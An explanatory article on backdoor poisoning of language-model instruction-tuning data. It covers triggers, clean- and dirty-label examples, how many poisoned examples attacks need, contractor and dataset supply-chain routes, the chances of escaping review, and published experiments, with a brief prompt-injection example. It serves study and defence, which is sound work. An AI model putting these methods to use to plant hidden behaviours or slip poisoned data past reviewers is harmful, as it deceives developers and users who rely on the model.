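# Poisoning instruction-tuning data: how few examples an attack needs

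## What instruction data is and what it means to poison it

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. The pairs come from users, crowdworkers, contractors, outside vendors and people who upload public datasets. Anyone who supplies pairs can plant a few that teach the model something its developer never intended. This is called data poisoning. A poisoned model can behave normally on almost all inputs and misbehave only on those the attacker chose in advance. How worried a developer should be depends largely on how many planted examples the attack needs.

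### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train models after the first, largest stage, contains an ordinary instruction-response pair. The instruction is a question about how to improve sleep quality, and the response is advice to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day and sleep in a quiet, dark bedroom.

Software first cuts both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the instruction and assigns a probability to every token that could open the response. Then, given the token that really does open it, the model assigns probabilities for the second position, and so on to the end. The loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit the response in the dataset. For an instruction x and a response of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

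L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model assigns "caffeine" a probability of 0.2 where the word occurs, that token adds about 1.61 to the sum, compared with about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

The training program then computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) grew slightly. In the simplest version, the program moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. The moves in instruction tuning are small. Lambert reports that the open model OLMo 2's developers used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning, thirty times less. They also averaged each step over a batch of 256 prompts, so a single pair about sleep accounts for a tiny part of one small step, and a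 lasting change needs many steps in the same direction.

The sum runs over the response only. Developers usually mask the instruction by setting the loss on its tokens to zero. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on those tokens wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Each prediction in the response still depends on the words before it, including the instruction, so the update also changes how the instruction affects the response. An attacker can therefore put the condition in the instruction and the behaviour in the response.

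Instruction tuning follows pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. When Lambert gave a large pretrained model the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the name and then continued with other officeholders, executive orders and scraps of web page. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on question-and-answer data and produces a model that replies and stops. Developers then commonly train on preference data, which records human judgements of which of two responses is better, and after that on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, these later stages can repair some noise in the instruction data. A pattern planted on purpose may be harder to remove than noise.

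The instruction stage also uses little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) contrasted the trillions of tokens in pretraining with the roughly 10,000 conversations that were then enough for a good chatbot, and argued that if so little data can improve a model's behaviour, a small amount can also make it worse. Datasets have grown since. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition, puts the number of prompts for an excellent starting model at around a million.

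### A film title that makes every review positive

Suppose a developer collects pairs in which the instruction quotes a film review and asks whether it is positive or negative, and the response is the correct word. A contributor wants the model to treat every review of an invented film, *The Copper Lighthouse*, as positive. He submits pairs that mention the title, all with the response "positive". Each is a **poisoned example**, a training example planted to change what the model learns.

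If the plan works, the trained model has a **backdoor**, a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The **trigger** is the word, phrase or other input feature that activates the backdoor, here the film's title. The model now classifies a harsh review of *The Copper Lighthouse* as positive, but still classifies a harsh review of any other film as negative. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses "backdoor pattern" for what most papers call a trigger.

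The contributor can submit positive reviews with the correct response, "positive", which are called **clean-label** examples, or negative reviews with the incorrect response "positive", which are called **dirty-label** examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, point out that clean-label examples can get past a human who inspects the data, and would keep their effect even if the developer replaced the responses with newly written ones. Dirty-label examples are suited to attacking a developer who trains on user data without inspecting it.

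Wan and colleagues use a far simpler classifier to suggest why wrong labels teach more. It gives each phrase a single weight and adds up the weights of the phrases present, and a standard formula turns the total into a probability p that the review is positive. When an example is labeled "positive" and names the film once, a training step raises the title's weight in proportion to 1 − p. For a warm review, p may already be 0.95, which makes 1 − p only 0.05. For a savage review, p may be 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95 and the increase is nineteen times as large. The step also raises the weights of words such as "dull" and "lifeless", but thousands of honest reviews lower them again. If none of those reviews mentions *The Copper Lighthouse*, the title keeps its added weight. A language model has no single weight for a film title, so this is only an intuition, but it matches the direction of the results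 on real models.

The two terms are harder to apply outside classification. A question about sleep has no single correct answer, so "correct label" has no exact meaning. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* treats the response as the label and requires a clean-label example to have a meaningful, grammatical response that follows the instruction. A response that answers the question properly but also slips in a brand name meets these requirements.

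In trigger-free poisoning, an ordinary topic or task, rather than a special phrase, sets off the behaviour. In the benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026), for example, the model learns to work the attacker's content into its answers on one kind of task.

### Count, share and exposures

Three quantities describe how much poison a training run contains, and papers do not always specify which one they report. The **poison count**, k, is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The **poison share** is k divided by N, the total number of training examples. **Exposures** are k multiplied by the number of epochs (passes over the data).

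One hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a training set of 10,000 examples and 0.01% of a set of 1,000,000. Training for ten epochs produces 1,000 exposures to poisoned examples in either case, but their share stays the same because the clean examples are also repeated ten times.

Comparing the number of poisoned examples across papers can mislead by a factor of ten, because training runs differ in their number of epochs. Wan and colleagues trained for ten epochs and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* for three, while Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned an open Llama model for one. The same 100 examples would come to 1,000 exposures in the first setting, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. Even equal numbers of exposures are not equivalent, since ten passes over one example may teach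 less, or something narrower, than ten different examples.

The poisoned share of a dataset depends on whether you count examples or tokens. The standard attack in *PoisonForge* uses 10 poisoned pairs, about 1% of the examples. In a representative configuration, those pairs contain roughly 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens, or 1.8%.

### How researchers judge an attack

The main measure of an attack is its **attack success rate** (ASR), the share of test inputs meeting the attacker's condition on which the planted behaviour appears. For the film, a tester would take 200 savage reviews that name *The Copper Lighthouse* and count how many the model labels positive. If it labels 180 positive, the ASR is 90%. An unpoisoned model also mislabels some reviews, so the ASR means little without the same test on an unpoisoned model, which Wan and colleagues ran. The threshold for success also varies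 between studies. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call software tools, counts a backdoor as installed only if the ASR is at least 90%, while Souly and colleagues use 80% in some of their comparisons. Lower thresholds tend to produce lower estimates of how many examples an attack needs.

A high ASR alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. A model that calls every review positive scores 100%, but it is broken in a way its developer would soon notice. Researchers therefore also test inputs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues report clean accuracy, the share of such inputs on which the planted behaviour does not appear, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs with a phrase that resembles the trigger. In the film example, the near-trigger test would use reviews of another film with a very similar title. Some recent backdoored models rarely produce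 the behaviour without the trigger. Among the *SilentCall* runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed it on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts.

The last measure is general ability, which researchers test with ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In 2025 Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned version of Pythia, an open model from 2023, with the clean original on eight benchmarks and found no difference larger than one percentage point. They also tested Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on an easy science benchmark, though each score rests on only 100 questions. The original model answered 95% correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it answered 75% correctly if 100 of the examples were poisoned and 50% if none were. The fine-tuning itself lowered the score, partly because it left the model bad at replying with the letter of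 a multiple-choice option. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that had the same training minus the poison. *PoisonForge* has since made this a condition of the attack, requiring quality on other tasks to stay comparable to that of a model trained on clean data alone.

Good benchmark scores give a defender almost no evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, because the benchmark questions hardly ever contain the trigger.

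### Prompt injection and honest mistakes

People often confuse poisoning with prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as an application's designer. An example of prompt injection is a review that ends with an instruction to answer "positive", which the model reading it obeys. Prompt injection acts while the model is in use and doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the text leaves the model's input. Poisoning acts during training and its effect stays in the weights, so every copy of the model has it.

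Poisoning and prompt injection can look alike, since in both cases some text in the input precedes the bad behaviour. One way to distinguish them is to give the same input to a model that was not trained on the suspect data. An injected instruction may well work on that model too, but a trigger planted by poisoning, such as the title *The Copper Lighthouse*, will have no effect.

Honest annotation errors are harder to distinguish from poisoning, at least individually. A crowdworker who mistakenly marks a negative review as positive produces exactly what a dirty-label attacker would. Such errors are common. When Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for candidate examples, they found many with wrong labels and had to remove them by hand. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that involve no adversary from their taxonomy, but the effect on the model depends on whether the errors follow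 a pattern, not on intent. Random mistakes fall on many films and in both directions, so their effects on any one title largely cancel, whereas an attacker's examples all push the same title the same way. Honest errors can also follow a pattern, for instance if one annotator takes all sarcasm for praise, and a model may then learn that pattern just as it would learn a backdoor. Clean-label poisoning contains no labelling errors, so a search for mislabelled data misses it.

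### A count or a share?

The number of poisoned examples an attacker must get into the training set is a rough measure of the effort an attack takes. The main question about these attacks is whether that number grows with the size of the set. If 100 poisoned examples are just enough in a training set of 10,000, an attack might need 100 examples whatever the size of the set, or it might need 1% of the set.

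| Training examples (N) | Needed if a 1% share decides | Needed if a count of 100 decides | Share at a count of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

If an attack's success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, a developer can gain protection by collecting more clean data, and an attacker targeting a million-example set needs an operation large enough to leave traces. But if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, adding clean data doesn't make the model safer, and it makes the poison harder to find. A volume-based alarm, which fires when the amount or share of suspect, repeated or single-source data passes a threshold, would then be measuring the wrong quantity.

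Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) observe in *Homeopathic Learning* that researchers have usually described the strength of an attack by the fraction of data that is poisoned. This assumes the first rule. The paper also reports backdoors that grow stronger when clean data of the same kind is added to the poisoned data, which neither column of the table allows for. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is also unsettled. Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that about 100 could suffice on models of the time, while in the 2026 experiments of *SilentCall*, on a newer model and a different behaviour, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750.

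## How outsiders' examples get into the training data

Whether 100 or 750 poisoned examples is a lot depends on who has to write them. Developers take instruction data from many kinds of outsiders. Some write only the instruction, some only the response, and some both. Their submissions also differ in who reads them before training and how many the developer keeps.

### Prompts and feedback from users

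Anyone with a chatbot account can write a prompt that the developer may later train on. Wan and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022 to follow instructions, using prompts that customers had submitted through the company's online interface. In that arrangement, a contractor can write the response to a user's instruction.

Some attacks require control of only the instruction. A user could submit positive reviews of *The Copper Lighthouse*, each with a request to classify it as positive or negative. A contractor unaware of the plan would correctly answer "positive", completing a clean-label poisoned example. The user could not plant a behaviour that needs a bad response, such as a wrong label or an advertisement inside the answer, unless the developer also trained on responses the user wrote, such as corrections to the chatbot's answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down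 gives the user less control because it only rates text the model produced. Developers can turn such ratings into preference data, but poisoned ratings are a separate problem.

An attacker who submits prompts as an ordinary user will mainly have difficulty getting them selected for training, because a popular chatbot receives far more prompts than its developer needs. If the developer keeps one prompt in 1,000 at random, an attacker who wants 100 in the training set has to submit about 100,000, and the developer would probably notice that many prompts about one obscure film. Selection is rarely random, so the number required could be much lower or higher for a given kind of prompt. A developer can estimate it from its own records, which an outside attacker does not have.

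### Open collections and merged datasets

An open collection lets outsiders contribute whole tasks, so a contributor controls both the instructions and the responses. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large academic collection from 2022, groups its examples by task, and Wan and colleagues note that its organisers encouraged anyone to submit. It is still in use, and the 2026 benchmark *PoisonForge* takes both its target tasks and its harmless tasks from it. The maintainers can review submissions, but a reviewer who checks only whether the task makes sense and the answers are right will pass a clean-label example.

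A contributor may not need access to the task he wants to corrupt. In 2023 Wan and colleagues trained versions of T5, an older Google model, on ten datasets, five of them poisoned, and the planted behaviour appeared on thirteen classification tasks outside those ten. But in *PoisonForge*, where the task itself sets off the behaviour, the attacker's content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses on other tasks, averaged over all the models and settings. Knowing which task a suspicious contributor worked on therefore gives a maintainer a good idea of where to look for trigger-free poisoning, but helps much less if the attack uses a phrase that can appear in any task.

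Many developers download finished datasets and merge them without ever dealing with contributors. Google trained its 2022 model FLAN-PaLM on a combination of more than a thousand open-source datasets, according to Wan and colleagues. *PoisonForge* describes the current practice of downloading data from public repositories such as Hugging Face, or buying it from vendors, as an unverified supply chain. On a public repository, the uploader controls everything in the file, and the developer who downloads it may be the first person to inspect it. Spending an hour on each of a thousand datasets would take one person about half a working year, and an hour is not long enough to read most datasets.

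Merging datasets also hides where an example came from. If someone copies part of dataset A, including a few poisoned pairs, into dataset B, a developer who downloads B has no reason to think about A's contributors. Removing A from the repository later would not remove the pairs from B. The developer could trace them only if B's maker had recorded each pair's source.

### Crowdworkers and contractors

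On a crowdwork platform, a developer posts many small paid tasks, and workers who meet the entry conditions take them. Depending on the task, a worker controls the question, the answer or both. The developer can give the same question to several workers and compare their answers. This works well for labels but less well for open-ended writing, where honest workers also give very different answers.

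For more specialised data, developers use vendors that recruit contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply people to the large AI companies. Their recruits include programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its outputs. A contractor who writes both a prompt and its ideal response has the same control as someone who uploads a public dataset. The contractor's work is also more likely to reach the training run, because the customer has paid for it.

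Joining Mercor is harder than opening a chatbot account. Applicants take a video assessment with an AI avatar, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. The assessment selects for skill but does little to detect bad intentions, so a qualified expert with a grudge would pass as easily as any other. It also doesn't establish who later does the work.

Conditions after hiring may matter as much. One contractor told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, while workers had pay withheld for tasks that ran over and the project's workforce tripled. Hurried people make more honest mistakes, which make a planted one harder to recognise. Tripling the staff also brings in many contributors with no earlier work on the project to compare with their new work.

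Contractors often do not know whose model they are training. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* presents this as a grievance of Mercor's workers, but it also hinders attackers who want to target one company's model, since they cannot simply ask for that company's project. It is less of an obstacle to attackers who would accept any large developer's model, and it offers no protection if the work itself reveals the customer.

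Vendors may watch their workers closely, but a fluent, correct response looks the same on screen whether or not it is part of an attack. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with its clients. Mercor disputes the claims. Even if they are accurate, screenshots would mostly show whether someone was working and which programs were open.

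Vendors now sell more than written pairs. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, they also sell simulated software in which a model practises a task, and a rubric for grading its attempts, which they often hire experts to write. The expert then decides which responses the training rewards without writing any of them. This isn't instruction tuning, but the same companies and many of the same kinds of worker supply both. ChinaTalk counted at least nine American companies selling data to Chinese laboratories, in a trade worth roughly half a billion dollars. A dishonest contractor at a vendor with many customers might therefore work on models from rival companies or countries without seeking them out.

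### When one submission becomes several examples

Developers also use models to produce training data, and a model can rewrite one human submission in several ways. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that trains a safety classifier rather than an instruction-tuned assistant. Each submission became about three training examples on average. At that rate, 34 submissions would yield just over 100.

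When software rewrites outside submissions to make more training examples, this helps an attacker only if the planted pattern survives the rewriting. A paraphrase may drop an odd phrase but keep a slanted opinion. The number of poisoned examples also no longer equals the number of outside submissions, so a developer who knows that a suspect contributor sent in 20 items also needs to know how many examples the software made from them.

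### How many people an attack needs

The number of training examples each contributor supplies depends on how the developer divides the work. The figures usually given for InstructGPT are about 40 contractors and 13,000 training prompts, an average of 325 prompts per contractor. For its 2023 model Dolly 2.0, the enterprise software company Databricks recruited 5,000 employees to help produce 15,000 prompt-response pairs, according to Willison's *Free Dolly*. That is three pairs per employee, if everyone took part equally.

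Published attacks suggest a rough range of 10 to 750 for the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. In *PoisonForge*, ten were enough for a success rate above 70% on 11 of the 12 models, in the setting where each was most vulnerable. Wan and colleagues needed roughly 100 in 2023, and *SilentCall* used 750.

| Poisoned examples needed | Contributors needed at 325 examples each | Contributors needed at 3 examples each |
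|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 34 |
| 750 | 3 | 250 |

One person on a team like InstructGPT's could supply 100 poisoned examples and still do honest work most of the time. The same attack on a project like Dolly would require 34 employees to agree to poison every example they contribute, and any one of them could report the rest.

The Dolly figure is uncertain. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reported that the company gave the task to all 5,000 employees, but some may not have done it. If only 500 people had written the 15,000 pairs, the average would be 30, and four of them could have supplied 100. Volunteers also rarely contribute equally, and a single enthusiast might have written 100 pairs without seeming strange, so the largest number that one person can contribute is more informative than the average.

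Databricks asked its employees for a loose mix of questions and answers, summaries and creative prose, which gave them considerable freedom in writing both the instructions and the responses. The company then released the collection under a licence that allows reuse, so any poisoned examples in it could have reached models built by developers with no connection to Databricks.

Time is another way to measure the effort. If a careful expert example takes half an hour to write, 100 take 50 hours, a little over a week of full-time work, and 750 take more than nine weeks. Ordinary contractors already do this much work, and a vendor would pay the attacker for it.

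Reviewing examples by contributor can help a defender find poisoned data. One hundred poisoned examples make up 0.8% of a 13,000-example dataset, but 31% of the work of a contractor who wrote 325. A reviewer who reads one contractor's work together is much more likely to notice a pattern than one who reads a random sample of the whole dataset. This method has no such advantage when each person contributes only three examples, because three are too few to show a pattern.

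The effectiveness of random review depends mostly on whether reviewers can recognise a poisoned example. Suppose they read 10% of the dataset and recognise half of the poisoned examples they read. Each poisoned example then has a 5% chance of discovery, and the chance that 100 of them all get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the examples are clean-label and reviewers recognise only one in a hundred, that chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An attack with only ten examples has a 60% chance of escaping even reviewers who recognise half. These figures assume that each discovery is independent. That assumption favours the attacker in one respect, because a sensible reviewer who found one bad example would check everything else the same person had written.

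None of this shows how often infiltration would succeed. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could infiltrate the external contractors who supply much fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well than the poisoning of public web pages. Their experiments assume an attacker who can already modify a fixed number of training examples. Wan and colleagues assume one who can place perhaps 50 to 500 examples, and *PoisonForge* assumes one who can insert a small number of pairs. These studies measure the effect of poisoned examples already in the dataset. A full estimate of the risk also needs the chance of an attacker getting them there.

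### The Mercor breach

A security failure in March 2026 gives some idea of how exposed a data vendor can be. It began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hacking group TeamPCP obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and published two malicious versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes. The added code collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran it.

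Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by compromised LiteLLM packages, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Much of the other information about the incident comes from people with an interest in the story. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and it published samples. A Mercor spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had accessed, copied or misused customer or contractor data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

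After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class-action suits, PYMNTS reported. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers, according to The Next Web. That number is a rough guide to the size of such a workforce, since it includes customers and former contractors.

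All of these reports concern stolen or exposed data, and none describes anyone altering a training example. An attacker who copies a dataset has not poisoned it unless they also change it and the change remains in the version the developer trains on. The malicious code searched for database credentials, which can in some cases let an intruder write as well as read, so customers had reason to check whether their data had been changed. But that possibility is not evidence of poisoning, so the Mercor case should not count as an example of it.

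The theft could still make a later attack easier. The Next Web reported that the exposed material may include the customers' criteria for selecting data and protocols for labelling it. An attacker who had these could better predict which submissions a developer would keep. The attacker might also learn which project belongs to which company, and then it would no longer help that contractors don't know who their customer is.

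The LiteLLM attack resembles the poisoning of a public dataset more closely than what happened to Mercor does. The attackers used a maintainer's credentials to alter a file that many organisations downloaded under a name they trusted. Anyone who stole the login of a popular dataset's maintainer could try the same. The malicious LiteLLM code was discovered within hours, but we can't infer from this how long an altered dataset would go unnoticed. Security tools can detect malicious software by what it does on the victim's machine, such as sending passwords to an unfamiliar server, whereas a poisoned training example is ordinary text that does nothing when someone opens the file.

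### Campaigns to poison the web

The public web is the largest source of outsiders' text, though it is used mainly for pretraining. Web text reaches instruction data when developers turn web pages into question-and-answer pairs. Carlini and colleagues concluded in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an adversary could feasibly alter the web data that models learn from. Souly and colleagues built on that conclusion in 2025 by using 250 documents to plant backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

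People were openly trying to corrupt training data before 2026. Some artists, for example, used software that embeds disruptive data in their images. Two newer campaigns date from 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described one of them, a project launched in January that asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers say on the project's website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A single unnamed source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. If this is true, some people who want to damage models may have better access to training data than any website owner. Nobody has shown that the project has affected a model.

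A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was getting the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can include false claims from pages retrieved at the time of the query, so the episode is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning and is not evidence that the group has reached a training set.

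These campaigns are evidence that thousands of people are interested in corrupting models and that some are willing to try. They are weaker evidence of interest in backdoors, since Poison Fountain, for one, promises a practically endless supply of bad code to make models generally worse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that large AI companies filter and review their data before training, which makes their models hard to damage in this way. It describes the specialised systems of hospitals, banks and government agencies as more attractive targets, because these often use narrower datasets and have fewer security checks.

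## How examples tied to a phrase change a model

A poisoned example, like a clean one, changes the model only through the gradient it contributes during training. Whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share therefore depends partly on how strongly the gradients from clean examples counteract those from poisoned ones. Nobody can work this out by hand for a language model with billions of weights, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough for the simple classifier that Wan and colleagues used as a thought experiment.

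### The weight of a film title

With x for the number of times a phrase occurs in a review and w for its weight, the sum s and the logistic function that turns it into the probability p of "positive" are:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T·x_T

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs and w_T is its weight. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12, so the classifier predicts "positive" whenever the sum is above zero.

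If the response in the dataset is "positive", the loss is −log p. Raising the sum slightly lowers this loss at a rate of 1 − p, and raising the trigger's weight raises the sum at a rate of x_T. Multiplying the two gives the gradient on the trigger's weight:

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T · (1 − p)

The factor 1 − p, the size of the model's mistake, makes dirty-label examples stronger. The factor x_T matters more for whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. If an example does not contain the trigger, x_T is zero, so the gradient is zero however wrong the model is about that example. The same is true of examples with the response "negative", whose gradient is x_T · p.

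### Three poisoned steps

Suppose a training example pairs a harsh review of *The Copper Lighthouse* with the false response "positive". The weights of the words outside the title sum to −2 and stay fixed, the title's weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 1. Each training step then adds 1 − p to the title's weight, where p is the probability the model gives to "positive".

| Poisoned steps so far | Title's weight | Sum | Probability of "positive" | Next step adds |
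|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −1.12 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.63 | −0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

After three steps the prediction flips. If the developer then adds a million clean reviews that never mention the film, each has a gradient of zero on the title's weight, which stays at 2.22. Three poisoned examples make up 30% of a set of ten and about 0.0003% of a set of a million, and the prediction flips in both cases. In this classifier, the flip depends on how many times the model trains on poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data, so one example seen three times has the same effect as three copies of it.

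The steps shrink as the model learns, and it takes nine more to push the probability for this review above 0.9. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of classifiers much like this one, reports a related effect. Attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength, because a very strong trigger pushes the loss into its tail, where the gradient is small.

By the same arithmetic, a clean-label example adds less to the title's weight than a mislabeled one. If the other words of a warm review sum to +2, the model already puts the probability of "positive" at 0.88, so the first example adds only 0.12. Three such examples bring the weight to 0.32. The attacker needs about 50 to get it past 2, where the model starts to label the savage review positive.

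Clean data can also help the attacker, which the example has hidden so far by holding the other words' weights fixed. Suppose instead that the review contains the words "dull" and "lifeless", each with a weight of −1, and that training can change all three weights. The first poisoned step adds 0.88 to each, which raises the sum from −2 to 0.64 and flips the prediction. But "dull" and "lifeless" now have weights of only −0.12, so the classifier makes mistakes about other films too. Honest reviews push those two weights back down, which makes the backdoor narrower and therefore harder to notice, but doesn't remove it. *SilentCall* reports a similar effect in real language models. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoored models kept the behaviour to 2% or less of untriggered prompts, a far lower proportion than in the other runs.

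### What the classifier leaves out

The clean reviews in this calculation never mention the film. Suppose one honest reviewer also hated it, and the developer adds that review with the correct response, "negative". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.56, so the training step lowers the title's weight by 0.56, to 1.67, and the prediction returns to "negative". Because one honest example can undo the attack, a phrase that is common in clean data is much harder to corrupt in this way than a rare one, at least in the linear classifier.

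Language models also share features between phrases. A model splits the film's title into tokens and processes them with weights that it also uses for other text about copper or lighthouses. Clean examples that never mention the film can still move those weights, though the movements may be small and in different directions.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplied the title's weight by 0.999, then 1,000 clean steps would reduce it from 2.22 to about 0.82 and the backdoor would be gone. Real settings usually shrink weights far less. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one millionth of the weight, so 10,000 steps remove about 1%.

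These three omissions all understate how much clean data harms a backdoor. The linear model also has a limitation that errs the other way, because its features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its own. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared a linear classifier with a single neuron that can learn a feature and respond to its square. When the poison share π is small, the trigger strength an attack needs grows as π^(−1/2) in the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) in the neuron. If an attacker cuts the poison share by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times stronger for the linear classifier and about 3.2 times stronger for the neuron. Safety estimates based on linear models could therefore be too optimistic.

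This result is hard to apply to text. Seddik and Seddik tested it on synthetic data and small images, where a trigger's strength is how far it shifts the input, and a phrase has no obvious equivalent. Their formulas also use the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. In their model, every clean input includes random noise, some of which lies in the trigger's direction, so clean data always affect what the model learns about the trigger. The film title is the opposite extreme because clean reviews never contain it. Instruction data probably fall between the two, closer to the film title if the trigger is rare.

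Poisoned examples all contain the same trigger, so the part of the gradient that comes from it is similar in each, even if the model has no single weight for the phrase. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the total for a batch as the number of poisoned examples multiplied by one shared gradient. The examples' other contents, such as plots, actors and reviewers' styles, vary, so their effects on the weights partly cancel.

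### The 2023 experiment

Wan and colleagues tested the idea on T5 models with between 770 million and 11 billion weights. They trained the models for ten epochs on ten datasets, five about sentiment and five about toxic language, using roughly 500 examples from each dataset. They divided the poisoned examples equally among three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets. An attack with 100 poisoned examples thus put 20 in each of those five datasets and made up about 2% of the training data.

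The trigger was the name of a fictional character. The researchers wanted the model to give the favourable answer, such as "positive" or "not toxic", about any text that named him. They tested it on thirteen unseen datasets, four about sentiment and nine about topics such as threats, insults and hate speech. They inserted the name into texts whose correct answer was unfavourable and counted how often the model gave the favourable one.

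| Poisoned examples | Type | Texts misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Dirty-label | 92.8% |
| 100 | Clean-label | 55.6% |
| 200 | Clean-label | 71.6% |
| 400 | Clean-label | 77.6% |

Dirty-label examples were stronger, as the gradient formula predicts, and even four times as many clean-label examples had less effect. But the gap was much smaller than the ratio of about 50 to 3 in the toy case. This may be because the researchers searched for correctly labelled texts that a similar model tended to misjudge, which keeps 1 − p high. The texts they found were often only marginally positive reviews, so someone checking for clean-label poison could miss it by concentrating on glowing praise.

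Phrases that weren't names also worked as triggers at comparable rates, including one that insults an actor. In the toy example, an insulting phrase would start with a negative weight, and the attack would need extra steps to overcome it. The attack also worked in reverse, with a misclassification rate of 81% when the researchers made the character's name a sign of negativity.

Single runs were noisy. The attack's effect broke its upward trend in one run of the largest model with 200 poisoned examples, though the average over three runs of a smaller model rose fairly steadily with the number of examples. One run at one poison count is therefore weak evidence of an exact threshold. Most of the change came between the third and sixth epochs, so the attack needed repeated exposure to the same examples.

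Wan and colleagues also tested whether the linear formula helped in choosing poisoned examples. With 100 dirty-label examples, those the formula favoured misled the model on 70.7% of the toxicity tests, compared with 37.7% for randomly chosen ones. But on the sentiment tests, random examples did better, at 83.8% against 69.2%. The linear classifier seems to capture some of how T5 learns, but it does not reliably predict which examples will work best.

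### Why the poison has to reach several tasks

In all thirteen test datasets, the model does roughly the same task, judging whether a text is good or bad in some respect. The spread of a planted association among them is therefore less surprising than it would be for translation or summarisation. For this reason, Wan and colleagues also tried a more ambitious attack, meant to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared.

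The experiments used 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks from separate categories. In the stronger version of the attack, the response in each poisoned example was the trigger phrase itself. Instead of repeating the phrase, the trained models often produced a single character or nothing at all. Their answers to triggered inputs averaged two characters, compared with about 27 for an unpoisoned model. A defender who searches only for the behaviour written in the poisoned examples could therefore miss this failure.

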